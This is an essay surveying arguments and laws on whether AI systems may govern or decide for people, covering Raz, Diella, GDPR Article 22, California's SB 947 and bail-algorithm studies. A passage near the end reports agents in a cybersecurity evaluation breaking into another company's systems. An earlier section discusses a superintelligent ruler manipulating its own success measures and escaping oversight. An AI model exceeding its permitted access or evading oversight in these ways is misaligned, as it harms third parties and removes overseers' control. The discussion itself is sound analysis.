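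That may be too quick, because finding an answer is often much harder than checking it. An AI system might discover a pension reform that no economist would have found, and still be able to explain who gains, who pays and why the finances balance. Citizens could then judge the reform without following the search that produced it. Rost's worry is most serious for decisions that cannot be checked in this way.

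### The argument from competence

Defenders of machine rule can ask what entitles people to keep deciding badly. Political experts are often overconfident, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that simple statistical rules forecast at least as well as they did. In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that citizens have a right not to suffer serious harm from incompetent political decisions. If a machine would make fewer such decisions, a government that refuses to use it wrongs the people who bear the consequences.

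A careful version of this argument requires the machine to be ethically sound as well as accurate, and requires ministers only to consult it and take its advice seriously. Even consultation may give the machine more power than it seems to, since a reliable adviser can acquire real authority.

An obvious objection to rule by AI is that nobody could punish a machine for a disastrous decision. Defenders answer that the useful purpose of blame is to prevent a repetition, and that engineers can correct an error in every copy of a system at once, whereas politicians repeat old mistakes. This is a fair point about errors, but voters also remove governments that competently pursue aims they reject, and correcting a system's errors would not give them that power.

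The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority provides a more systematic argument for obeying a competent machine. His "normal justification thesis", set out in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), holds that the normal way to justify authority is to show that people will act better on the reasons they already have if they accept its directives as binding than if they try to work out those reasons for themselves. For example, a driver in fog has good reason to avoid a collision. If she is more likely to avoid one by obeying a traffic controller than by trusting her own eyes, the controller has authority over her, even if she does not understand how the controller decides. The same argument seems to apply to a reliable AI system in the controller's place.

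Raz's theory supports a machine's authority less than this suggests, because it also requires that the matter be one on which it is better to get the right answer than to decide for oneself. Most people would rather choose their own spouse, even if an adviser would choose better. A people might reasonably feel the same about its constitution, though probably not about the safe dose of a drug. The condition does not settle which political choices people had better make for themselves, so the dispute about the value of self-government remains.

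Authority in Raz's sense also varies with the person and the subject. The government may have authority over most people on drug safety but none over a pharmacologist who knows more than its advisers. A machine could likewise gain authority over many people on many questions without having general authority over anyone.

Rost also doubts that people could judge a superintelligent system's track record. People can rely on an authority they don't understand only if they can judge its record, which requires some idea of what would have happened otherwise. Legislators can roughly judge a central bank by whether inflation stayed near its target. But a superintelligent system might change the economy so much that no comparison was possible. It could also anticipate and influence the measures of its success. If only the system could tell whether a measure captured what people cared about, they would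 have to rely on its judgment to decide whether to trust it.

This objection is very serious for a decision that a country makes once, such as going to war, and less serious for a machine that makes thousands of similar decisions with checkable results, such as whether a payment went to the right bank account. Raz's thesis therefore offers the least support for machine rule over critical social choices, many of which have no track record to inspect.

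Other defences of democracy do not depend on results. One, which Lechterman discusses, is that equal political power expresses the equal standing of citizens. He doubts that this argument excludes an AI ruler, because an AI would not live among people as a social superior or enjoy a king's privileges. But the people who built and maintained it would live among other citizens, and might gain the superior standing that egalitarians oppose.

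Lechterman's last defence is self-determination. People who take part in making the laws can see their society as partly their own work, whereas under an AI ruler they might feel alienated from it even if the laws served them well. He is unsure how much this matters and thinks many people would give up self-determination for a large reduction in injustice. But better performance does not answer the objection, because people can benefit from a law without having had a part in making it. If a people voted to install an AI ruler, that choice would be their own, but they would have less claim to the laws that followed if they could no longer withdraw the power.

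### Whether politics is a task for machines

Innerarity (2023), in *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy*, denies that a machine could make good political decisions, which the arguments so far allow. He accepts that a state could hand politics to machines, but argues that they would do it badly and that better technology would not change this. Algorithms solve problems that someone has already defined, whereas political disputes are often about what the problem is. One party may think a benefits scheme is failing because too many people cheat, another because it does not support a claimant whose father has nobody else to care for him at night. Parliament could not decide which failure to address just by collecting more data on claims.

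Innerarity's description of the technology is badly outdated. He presents it as relying on if-then rules and binary categories, and contrasts a child who can recognise a cat after two pictures with a machine that needs an enormous number. Current language models can work with vague questions, take account of context and set out several ways of defining a problem, so we can no longer safely assume that they cannot handle ambiguity.

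His point about contingency is better. He argues that politics begins when people have consulted the experts and analysed the data and it is still unclear what to do. Someone then has to decide without overwhelming reasons, and others must be free to challenge the decision and change it later. Parliament's choice of a savings ceiling is a decision of this kind. The ability to pick a figure does not qualify a machine to make that decision, since a coin toss could pick one too.

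So contingency weakens the main reason for preferring a machine, that it would be right more often, but does not make political decisions impossible for machines. The two kinds of question are usually mixed, since a savings ceiling also depends on forecasts of cost and hardship that a machine might make very well. Innerarity holds that a democracy's legitimacy rests on popular authorisation, not on the quality of its decisions. In *Governance of Algorithms* (2025), he again doubts that algorithms could take over the whole political process, citing both legitimacy and efficiency. The appeal to authorisation is easier to defend than the claim about what machines can never do.

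### Overseeing a more capable mind

Even if people authorised an AI ruler, they would need some way to hold it to account. Rost argues that existing theories of government assume "cognitive comparability", meaning that those who govern and those they govern have roughly similar minds. Nobody had to state this assumption, because every government so far has consisted of people.

A central bank shows how accountability works when experts know more than their overseers, but not vastly more. It publishes minutes, its governor testifies before the legislature, and politicians can decline to reappoint her. These checks are largely independent, so legislators can still question the governor if the minutes are uninformative, and politicians can still replace her if her answers are evasive.

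Rost expects the checks to fail together with a superintelligent system, because each requires overseers who can judge the system's performance. They could not make sense of its records or evaluate its testimony, and they might not know when to switch it off, even if they were able to. He still thinks technical progress, such as better tools for interpreting AI systems, might repair this failure of accountability. He thinks two other problems need new political theory. One is how a ruler could justify itself to people who cannot follow its reasons. The other is how people could avoid domination, meaning subjection to a power that can interfere with them at will, when they cannot effectively contest what it does.

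Limiting such a system to a few subjects might not help for long. A legislature impressed by its success could vote to give it more, an emergency could push it beyond its mandate, and the boundaries between subjects are vague. A democratic majority might support each extension.

Rost considers the objection that his standards come from democratic theory, so an AI ruler was bound to fail them. He replies that the standards are not rigged, because existing institutions get mixed results on them. That seems right, but a bigger limitation is that he analyses only one system. He acknowledges that several systems with different makers and aims might expose one another's mistakes, though citizens would then need a way to decide which to believe.

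Comparable minds also matter for a reason that applies to much less capable machines. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) argues that a liberal state depends on officials who disagree with one another and resist from within. The framers of the US Constitution divided power among institutions on the assumption that people would staff them, with the friction this involves. If a ministry, its inspectorate and the tribunal above it all relied on one AI system, they would remain separate in law but might seldom disagree, even if everyone understood the system perfectly.

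### Albania's AI minister

Albania has come closest to giving an AI system a place in government, at least in name. Diella, the procurement minister, began as a chatbot that helped citizens use the state's online portal. On 18 September 2025, parliament approved the cabinet in which Prime Minister Edi Rama had included it. In a recorded video shown to parliament, the avatar said that it had no personal ambitions or interests (ABC Color, *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo*, 2026), which is much what Plato wanted of his guardians.

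Albania had good reason to try something new, since the European Commission's annual reports repeatedly mention corruption in its procurement. Even an imperfect machine could improve on current practice. But the people who build and run a system can be corrupt even if the system has no interests. The state agency AKSHI develops and manages Diella, which runs on technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. Prosecutors allege that AKSHI officials rigged tenders for a criminal group, and have charged the agency's director. ABC Color reports that there is no sign that anyone used Diella itself for this.

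A year after the appointment, the head of the Public Procurement Agency told reporters that the project was still in development and the technical specifications were barely finished. The economy minister aims to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of next year, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, a 2026 government notice. In November 2026, Diella presented a new model of centralised purchasing in a video message, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. Under this model, AI would analyse risk and prepare documents, and Diella would manage a virtual file on each business, according to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*.

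Diella therefore reverses the pattern of the benefits office, where officials keep formal authority and a machine gains the real authority. It has a minister's title, but no public evidence shows that it decides tenders. It also has no track record, so Raz's thesis cannot yet support its authority. Parliament gave it some democratic authorisation by approving the cabinet, but that does not settle who answers for its decisions. The government never named anyone as legally responsible for them, and the opposition Democratic Party has taken the question to the Constitutional Court.

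People can understand procurement software, and a statute could name a responsible official now, so explaining this gap does not require a theory of superintelligence. Volkov's point that an algorithm may have no duties makes such a statute more urgent, because a bidder who loses unfairly needs someone who has duties.

The government has moved some way towards openness. Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, in November and said that the procurement process would not be "closed off on Diella's screen", according to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*. Losing bidders will be able to check every page by hand. If the pages contain the real grounds for an award, this would meet much of Lazar's requirement. Rama hopes that after a period of this checking, people will accept the results as deserved. By then, though, fewer people may know how to judge a tender without the system. A bidder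 who found a mistake would still need an official with the power to reverse the award.

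## Laws that reserve decisions for humans

Lawmakers who want to reserve a decision for humans have to specify which decisions the rule covers, who must make them, what reasons that person owes to the people affected, and what happens when an authority breaks the rule. Leaving out any of these makes the rule easy to evade. If parliament required "a human" to decide benefit claims but did not name a post, the office could hire a temp to click through a hundred files an hour. If the rule had no remedy, a woman could prove that a machine had refused her claim and still not get the money.

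In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government sent automated debt notices to people who had received welfare payments, and gradually removed human review of them. Hundreds of thousands of the debts later turned out to be unlawful. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) notes that it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable. The software crudely averaged people's annual income and was not AI in any meaningful sense, so a limit that applied only to advanced systems would not have covered it.

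### Locke's rule and its American descendants

John Locke applied a limit of this kind to the legislature itself. In section 141 of the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he argues that a legislature may not transfer its power to make laws, because the people granted it only the power "to make laws, and not to make legislators".

Locke's argument would apply even to an AI system that wrote better statutes than any member of parliament, so it would remain a reason for a limit even if machines stopped making errors. But it restricts only the legislature. It would not apply if the people themselves rewrote their constitution to install an AI legislator, because they would be granting the power directly. Locke would then need a different objection, such as his claim in section 135 that nobody can give another arbitrary power over his own life. But an AI legislator that had to obey a constitution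 might not have arbitrary power.

American courts derived a related rule, the nondelegation doctrine, from the opening of the US Constitution, which gives all federal legislative power to Congress. Since *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), Congress may let an agency make binding rules as long as the statute supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide it, and the Supreme Court has accepted principles as loose as regulating in the public interest. By 2025, when it upheld a broad delegation to the communications regulator, the Court had struck down only two statutes on this ground, both in 1935. Under the newer "major questions" doctrine, an agency also needs explicit authorization from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance.

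The Court has been warier of giving power to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), it rejected a law under which a majority of coal producers and miners could fix hours and wages for the rest. Four years later it upheld a law that let producers propose coal prices, because a public commission had the final say. An agency that takes recommendations from a vendor's AI system could cite the later case, provided the agency really does decide.

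A separate American rule concerns outsourcing. A federal statute of 1998 defines a function as "inherently governmental" if it is so intimately related to the public interest that federal employees must perform it. The definition includes making value judgements for the government, but normally excludes gathering information and giving advice. Congress wrote it with contractors in mind, and it is unclear how far it restricts software that an agency runs itself. A 2011 policy letter from the Office of Federal Procurement Policy goes further on advice, telling agencies not to let a contractor's work become so extensive, or so close to the final product, that it effectively pre-empts the officials' decision. Rules on AI seldom include such a direct test of who really makes the decision.

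The legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that much government use of machine learning would satisfy American public law. A learning algorithm needs a precisely stated objective, such as minimising wrong predictions about which claims are fraudulent, so whoever deploys it must supply a clearer principle than many statutes contain. The algorithm also has no business interests, unlike the coal producers, and in this respect resembles a measuring instrument. When courts decide how much procedure a claimant is due, they weigh her interest against the risk of error and the cost of extra safeguards, and this test favours an accurate, cheap system. Coglianese and Lehr still expected people to choose the objectives. They thought general rules would be harder to automate than individual rulings, because an algorithm that finds patterns in past data may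 not be able to predict the effects of a new rule.

Part of this argument is out of date, because an office can now instruct a language model to decide claims "fairly" without anyone stating a precise goal. The vendor's training also affects how the model applies that word, and no legislature approved that training. The broader conclusion probably still holds, since it rests mainly on how little American doctrine requires. Courts that accept "the public interest" as a guiding principle for an agency are unlikely to find an agency's instructions to its software too vague.

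Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, proposes administrative law as a model for choosing which decisions about governing AI to give to AI systems. Agencies know more than the legislatures and courts that oversee them and can drift from their purpose, and he sees the same two problems with AI. He suggests that people delegate for specific purposes under a guiding principle, require the system to give reasons and respond to public comments, and perhaps make some matters non-delegable, such as critical risk thresholds and the military use of autonomous AI. Even on these matters, he would accept AI design under significant human instruction and oversight, so his non-delegable category is closer to requiring human sign-off than to reserving the decision for humans.

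The duty to give reasons is the most useful part of Caputo's proposal. Even if a court cannot tell whether an agency chose the right pollution limit, it can check that the agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons, not a justification it invented afterwards. Caputo hopes that techniques for inspecting a model's workings could eventually offer a better guarantee of this than anyone has with human officials. The analogy between agencies and AI is weaker on sanctions. Congress can cut an agency's budget and a president can dismiss many agency heads, but neither threat would deter software. Caputo calls his analysis preliminary.

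### Where to draw the line

In Germany, whether a machine may decide alone depends mainly on whether the law leaves the authority a choice. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, which took effect in 2017, allows a fully automated administrative decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". An authority has discretion if it may choose what to do once the facts are clear. It has a margin of assessment if courts defer to its judgement, as they do over exam marks.

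German lawyers distinguish both of these from ordinary vagueness. Courts normally review the application of a vague term in full, on the theory that it has one correct reading. "Reasonable efforts" to find work could therefore fall outside the ban, even though applying it to a woman who cares for her father at night takes judgement. Many benefits instead come under section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code, which allows full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. The authority must consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automated process would not pick up.

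Lawmakers may also respond to Section 35a by removing discretion so that machines can decide. Parliament could replace "reasonable efforts" with a list of accepted excuses, and a carer whose situation was not on the list would lose. Denmark has openly pursued a similar approach since 2018, when it began requiring ministries to write "digital-ready" legislation, with simple rules and objective criteria that suit automated processing. Such laws can be clearer and faster for most people, but they require drafters to anticipate unusual cases that officials would otherwise judge as they arose.

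France's Constitutional Council instead required that algorithmic decisions be explainable. Its decision 2018-765 DC, of June 2018, upheld a law that allowed public authorities to make individual decisions by algorithm alone. But the authority must control the system well enough to explain to the person affected, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it was applied to them. The Council concluded that an authority may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation, or on one whose workings it cannot explain because of a protected secret. A model that the vendor freezes after training does not revise its rules while in use, so it might avoid the first ban, but the authority would still have to explain the result.

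Explicability is an unstable criterion because research can change which systems meet it. If someone built a model whose explanations were reliably true, a French authority could let it judge every carer's excuse. That would be sensible if opacity were the only problem with automated decisions, but not if people are also entitled to have another person judge their case.

In *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, the security technologist Schneier (2025) distinguishes questions of fact from questions of judgement. Whether a tumour is cancerous is a question of fact, so he would use whichever tool is more accurate. He thinks people should decide immigration policy, because the right policy depends on what a society values.

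Schneier imagines that once people have worked out the rules, machines could apply them and return the hard cases to people, but a machine would then decide which cases are hard. A system that classified night-time care as a routine refusal would never return the woman's file, and no official would learn that her case required judgement. The office could reduce this problem by having officials decide a random sample of the supposedly easy cases from scratch.

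Engin and colleagues propose the widest criterion, a "Non-Delegable Core" of decisions that determine fundamental rights, exercise coercive power, have irreversible consequences or call for moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. They require a human to be present when such a decision is made, and do not accept reviewing the output afterwards as enough. Their reason is that someone must bear responsibility and face sanction or removal, which an algorithm cannot do. They leave open whether people decide better than machines, and they expect the pressure to delegate to grow as systems improve.

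Engin and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people write the rules an algorithm follows, so its decisions are really theirs. They reply that rules written in advance don't fully cover the decisions in question. The second is that another AI system could supervise the first. They reply that this adds a layer of supervision but still leaves no responsible person at the end. The objection they take most seriously, which they associate with Coglianese and Lehr among others, is that algorithms can be more consistent than a bureaucracy and easier to inspect and contest. They accept these gains as real, but deny that better outputs settle who is responsible for them.

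The criterion seems too broad if meeting any one of its conditions is enough. Engin and colleagues count a single welfare determination as part of the core, and "coercive power", read literally, would also cover a speeding fine triggered by a roadside camera. Some countries already issue such fines automatically, and few drivers think an official should have considered each one.

Accountability probably doesn't require a human to be present at each decision, either. Engin and colleagues themselves say that ministers used to be responsible for every decision made under their authority. Those ministers can have seen very few of the decisions. Parliament could make a minister answer for software in the same way. The best objection is probably that an official was involved in each of those older decisions and could explain it when the minister asked. If nobody in the department can explain the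 software's decisions, the minister's responsibility amounts to little more than resigning when things go wrong. Responsibility also has to fall on the right department, and powers over a system may be split between governments. In the UK, for example, Scotland and Wales run their own health services, but Westminster controls the data protection and medical device rules for AI systems used in them.

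### Rights against decisions by machine alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. A public authority will usually need the exception for laws, so the state can authorise its own automated decisions, as it did in the French statute that the Constitutional Council upheld.

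The word "solely" leaves a loophole, since an authority can add a person to the process. The EU's Court of Justice partly closed it in the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan, and she wanted to know how SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency would not have to explain the score, because it would not count as the decider, and the bank would be unable to explain it.

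This reasoning applies to whatever determines the outcome in practice, even if someone else formally makes the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. A benefits office whose staff nearly always followed a vendor's recommendation might be in a similar position. But the judgment does not specify how heavily officials must rely on a system, and a claimant is unlikely to have the figures she would need on how often they depart from it.

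In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The contract exception would apply even if a human could have made the same decision. A draft compromise among the member states appeared to remove the changes to Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a digital rights network that welcomed the removal. The member states agreed their position in October 2026, as announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations will begin once the European Parliament has its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, so the original Article 22 remains law for now.

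The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of the general restriction on solely automated decisions with permission subject to safeguards, although stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records. Under the new Article 22C of the UK GDPR, in force since 5 February 2026, someone who faces a significant decision made solely by automated processing must be able to learn about it, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. As Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, these safeguards do not apply if a person was meaningfully involved, even when AI advice materially influenced the outcome. The Act also lets ministers define by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

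Huq looks to older case law for protection, arguing that an authority that relies heavily on AI advice must inquire into whether the system is suitable and reliable. A benefits office, for instance, would have to find out whether anyone had tested its system on people who care for relatives. Huq draws on a 1976 case in which an education secretary had ordered the newly elected council of Tameside, near Manchester, to go ahead with a plan to abolish its grammar schools. He thought the council had too little time to select pupils for them, especially as teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The House of Lords ruled against him because a minister must take reasonable steps to inform himself before he decides, and he had not found out whether the council could manage a reasonable selection without the teachers.

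Unlike Article 22C, this duty covers advice, but it is fairly weak. An authority chooses what inquiries to make, and a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought them sufficient. The legal scholar Paul Craig suggests stricter review where AI threatens fundamental rights. Huq thinks the existing standard can be sufficient, because the more an authority relies on a system, the more central information about that system becomes to a rational decision. His argument is plausible, but courts would have to adopt it before a claimant could rely on it.

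### Oversight and corroboration

The EU's AI Act regulates the design of systems as well as their use. Its list of high-risk systems includes those that authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and those that help judges research and apply the law. Under Article 14, providers must build such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Experiments can test whether they resist it.

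Article 14 contains no general rule that a person must make the decision. It comes closest with software that identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. None of the high-risk duties apply yet. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, the EU adopted the AI part of its omnibus on 29 June 2026. This postponed the duties to December 2027 for uses such as benefits and courts, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

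Under California's SB 947, an employer's duties depend on how heavily it relies on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2026, a year after he vetoed its predecessor, SB 7 (Crowell & Moring, *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")*, 2026). From July 2027, an employer may not rely "solely" on such a system (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026). If the employer relies "primarily" on the system, a human must corroborate the decision, and the employer must tell the employee that the system was used this way and that a human corroborated the decision. The statute does not define "primarily". An employer who can show that the system's output was one factor among several does not have to have the decision corroborated or notify the employee.

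An earlier, stronger version of the bill required an independent human investigation whenever a system had assisted in the decision, according to a committee analysis from the California Legislature. Lawmakers also removed workers' right to sue, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show, and left enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. On passage, the office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, still described it as requiring human verification when employers use these systems to "assist" in dismissals, a broader requirement than the final text contains.

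Even where corroboration applies, the reviewer may use the same data that the system used. If a faulty scanner recorded a warehouse worker as idle, a manager could wrongly corroborate the record by reading the scanner's log. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, a small sum for a large employer, although a court can add punitive damages. The burden of proof is better designed, because once the authorities show that an employer used a system to make a decision, the employer must prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. A claimant relying on the *SCHUFA* judgment would benefit from a similar provision, because the office has the figures she needs.

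Another Californian law, SB 1120, sets a much firmer limit. Passed in 2024, it allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to decide for a health insurer that a treatment is not medically necessary. An AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care on that ground, and an insurer cannot avoid the rule by describing the tool as a secondary factor. The professional may still read the tool's recommendation before deciding.

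### Judges

Courts have adopted some of the clearest rules reserving decisions for humans, perhaps because judges write many of their own rules. In December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court declared that AI may not replace judges in deciding cases, however far the technology advances. AI output may serve only as a reference, and the judge is responsible for the ruling. But in the same document, the court encourages the use of software that warns when a ruling departs from those in similar cases. A judge who expects such a warning has a reason to follow the pattern, much like the benefits official who has to write a note whenever she disagrees.

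In July 2025, the High Court of Kerala in India issued a policy on AI for the state's district courts. Judges and staff may not use AI tools to reach findings, grant relief or write orders or judgments under any circumstances. They may use approved tools for limited purposes such as translation, but must verify the results, and each court must keep a record of its use of AI. Breaking the policy can lead to disciplinary action, but does not by itself give the losing party a new hearing.

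American courts have been more permissive. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis objected that the judge who sentenced him had consulted COMPAS, the risk program whose developer keeps its workings secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the score but not to let it determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Judges must give independent reasons for the sentence, and the report containing the score must carry warnings about its limits. Loomis lost, partly because the trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. A judge can sincerely believe this and be wrong, because people are poor at knowing what influenced them.

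France avoids this problem by leaving out the word "solely". Its data protection statute bars courts from basing any decision that assesses a person's behaviour on automated processing meant to evaluate aspects of their personality. A judge therefore cannot base a sentence even partly on such a score. The rule also deprives judges of any useful information a good score could provide.

### How the limits fail

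The most common gap in these laws concerns advice. Article 22, Article 22C and SB 947 impose their main duties only when a machine decides alone or predominantly, but an official who is free to reject a system's advice can still, in practice, let it decide. *SCHUFA* and the *Tameside* duty reduce this gap after the fact, if someone brings a case. A rule could instead require the official to record her own view before she sees the recommendation. That would at least create evidence of an independent judgement, though it would take up some of the time the software was supposed to save.

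Exceptions are the other main weakness. Systems on the AI Act's high-risk list can avoid its duties if they perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and do not profile people, and the provider is the first to assess whether a system qualifies. SB 947 lets a union agreement waive the whole statute if it protects workers from algorithmic management in other ways, and exempts some systems needed for federal defence or aircraft contracts. These exceptions have reasons; a union, for example, may well negotiate better terms than the statute offers. But the more general an exception is, the harder it is to predict from the rule who will decide. Article 22's exception for decisions authorised by law is so general that a legislature can use it for almost any public service if it adds suitable safeguards.

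AI agents raise a different difficulty, because these rules assume that a machine does what it is assigned to do. METR reported that, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent with access to a benefits office's payment system could stop a payment that only an official is allowed to stop. A statute can determine who is liable afterwards, but to prevent the agent from stopping the payment, the office would have to withhold the passwords it would need. A law that reserves such decisions for humans should probably require the office to do so.

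### Decisions about people and decisions about policy

Most of these rules protect identifiable people from decisions about them. Article 22 applies to the individual whose data a system processes. Section 35a covers administrative acts, which in German law settle individual cases, and the French rule also covers individual decisions. The AI Act's high-risk list includes systems meant to influence how people vote, but not systems that draft bills or propose budgets. A person may therefore have a right to a human decision on a claim even if an AI system wrote the rule that applies to it.

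Individual rights are also poorly suited to correcting a pattern across many decisions. If software treats night-time care as a poor excuse in ten thousand cases, each carer can appeal, but none can see the other files. Engin and colleagues therefore add an "aggregate" level to their core. An institution would have to monitor such patterns continuously and have the power to correct them, even if no single decision belonged to the core. Their main example is content moderation, where removing one post matters little but millions of removals can narrow public debate. For benefits, an inspectorate with access to every decision could monitor and correct these patterns, and could report to parliament when the software's decisions amounted to a new rule.

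Some laws limit the role of machines in policy-making. Constitutions usually reserve legislative seats for people, if only by implication. A member of the US House of Representatives, for example, must be at least twenty-five years old and have been a citizen for seven years. American agencies have to give reasons for new regulations and respond to significant public comments, whether a person or a machine wrote the first draft. The *Tameside* case concerned the schools of a whole district, so Huq's duty to inquire could apply to a minister who based a national policy on an AI forecast. The duty would not apply to an Act of Parliament, which English courts cannot strike down.

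These laws reserve voting and signing for humans, and sometimes the reasoning behind a decision, but rarely the drafting. In 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed a ChatGPT-written ordinance on stolen water meters. Ramiro Rosário, the councillor who proposed it, revealed ChatGPT's role only after the ordinance had become law, and said his colleagues would not have put it to a vote if they had known. The ordinance stood because people had cast all 36 votes.

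## What human reviewers do with machine advice

Laws that require human sign-off rest on the assumption that an official who is free to reject a machine's recommendation will notice when it is wrong. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) compared this assumption with research on how people use such systems. He collected 41 documents, most of them laws or bills. Some restrict decisions made by a machine alone, some direct officials to use their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. Green concluded that people cannot reliably do the checking that all three kinds of rule depend on.

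One reason is automation bias. An official may miss a problem because the system raised no alert, or follow bad advice despite the evidence in front of her. Both experts and novices do this. Training can reduce the bias but not remove it, and it persists even when people are explicitly told to verify the output. Police officers in London, for instance, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct about three times as often as they actually were.

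Green also draws on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 about the "ironies of automation". An organisation installs a machine because it outperforms the staff, and then asks the same staff to check it. Until a court date has passed, for example, a judge cannot check a prediction that the defendant will miss it. She can only make her own prediction, which is probably worse, and decide which of the two to believe.

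Reviewers also reject good advice. In several American jurisdictions, judges frequently detained defendants despite recommendations to release them, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. So reviewers can introduce their own errors as well as miss the machine's.

### When review adds errors

Suppose a system gets a share e of its cases wrong. A reviewer catches and corrects a share c of those errors, but she also wrongly overrides a share w of the correct answers. The share of final decisions that are wrong is then

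e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

where the first term is the errors she misses and the second is the errors she adds.

In a hypothetical benefits office, a system advises on 1,000 claims and gets 5% of them wrong. The official who reviews its advice corrects 30% of the 50 errors, which leaves 35, but she also overrides 4% of the 950 correct answers, which adds 38. The office ends up with 73 wrong decisions, or 7.3%, compared with 50 if it had followed the system every time. These numbers are invented, but an official could get such results without being careless.

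Review reduces errors only if w is below ec/(1 − e), about 1.6% in this example, which means that more than half of her overrides have to be right. The condition gets harder to meet as the machine improves. If the system were wrong on only 1% of claims and she still caught 30% of its errors, she would add more errors than she removed once she overrode more than about 0.3% of its correct answers.

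Some regulators warn that if officials almost always agree with a system, the decision is in effect automated, which implies that officials should disagree regularly. But an official who overrides the system on random claims, to prove that she is paying attention, reverses correct and incorrect answers at the same rate, so she improves accuracy only if the system is wrong more than half the time. Green advises agencies that don't trust a system without many overrides to improve it or stop using it.

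The formula gives all errors equal weight, but a legislature may consider some worse than others. Suppose the 15 errors the official corrects are all wrongful refusals, and the 38 she adds are all payments to people who did not quite qualify. If a wrongful refusal is three times as bad as a wrongful payment, her review does more good than harm. The formula also requires a standard for judging decisions right or wrong, so it hardly applies to parliament's choice of a savings ceiling.

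### Bail judges and their overrides

Researchers have studied bail more closely than most public decisions because they can measure whether a released defendant returns to court or is arrested again. The algorithms in these studies are statistical tools from before the spread of language models, so the results are out of date as evidence about the technology. But it is still common for a person to receive a machine's recommendation and make the final decision, as these judges did.

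Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, compared New York City judges with an algorithm trained on past cases. Nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so they relied on the fact that some judges are more lenient than others and that cases reach them more or less by chance. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, had the algorithm jail the riskiest of them until it matched a stricter judge's jailing rate, and compared the results. In their simulations, following the algorithm could cut crime, which here chiefly meant failing to appear in court, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime.

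This shows that the algorithm predicts better than judges do, but a good judge might still improve on its advice. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested whether judges do so, using 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool added up points for factors such as age and previous convictions, then recommended release or detention. Judges detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

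A judge might override the tool because her policy is more lenient than its designers', not because she has made a mistake. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the tool at her own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been rearrested if the tool had chosen which 80% to release. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70% would have done better by overriding it at random.

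The remaining 10% of judges beat the tool. They were no more experienced than their colleagues and overrode the tool about as often, but they made better use of facts that it did not have. In a survey, they said they considered mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when setting bail, whereas the weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher on low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

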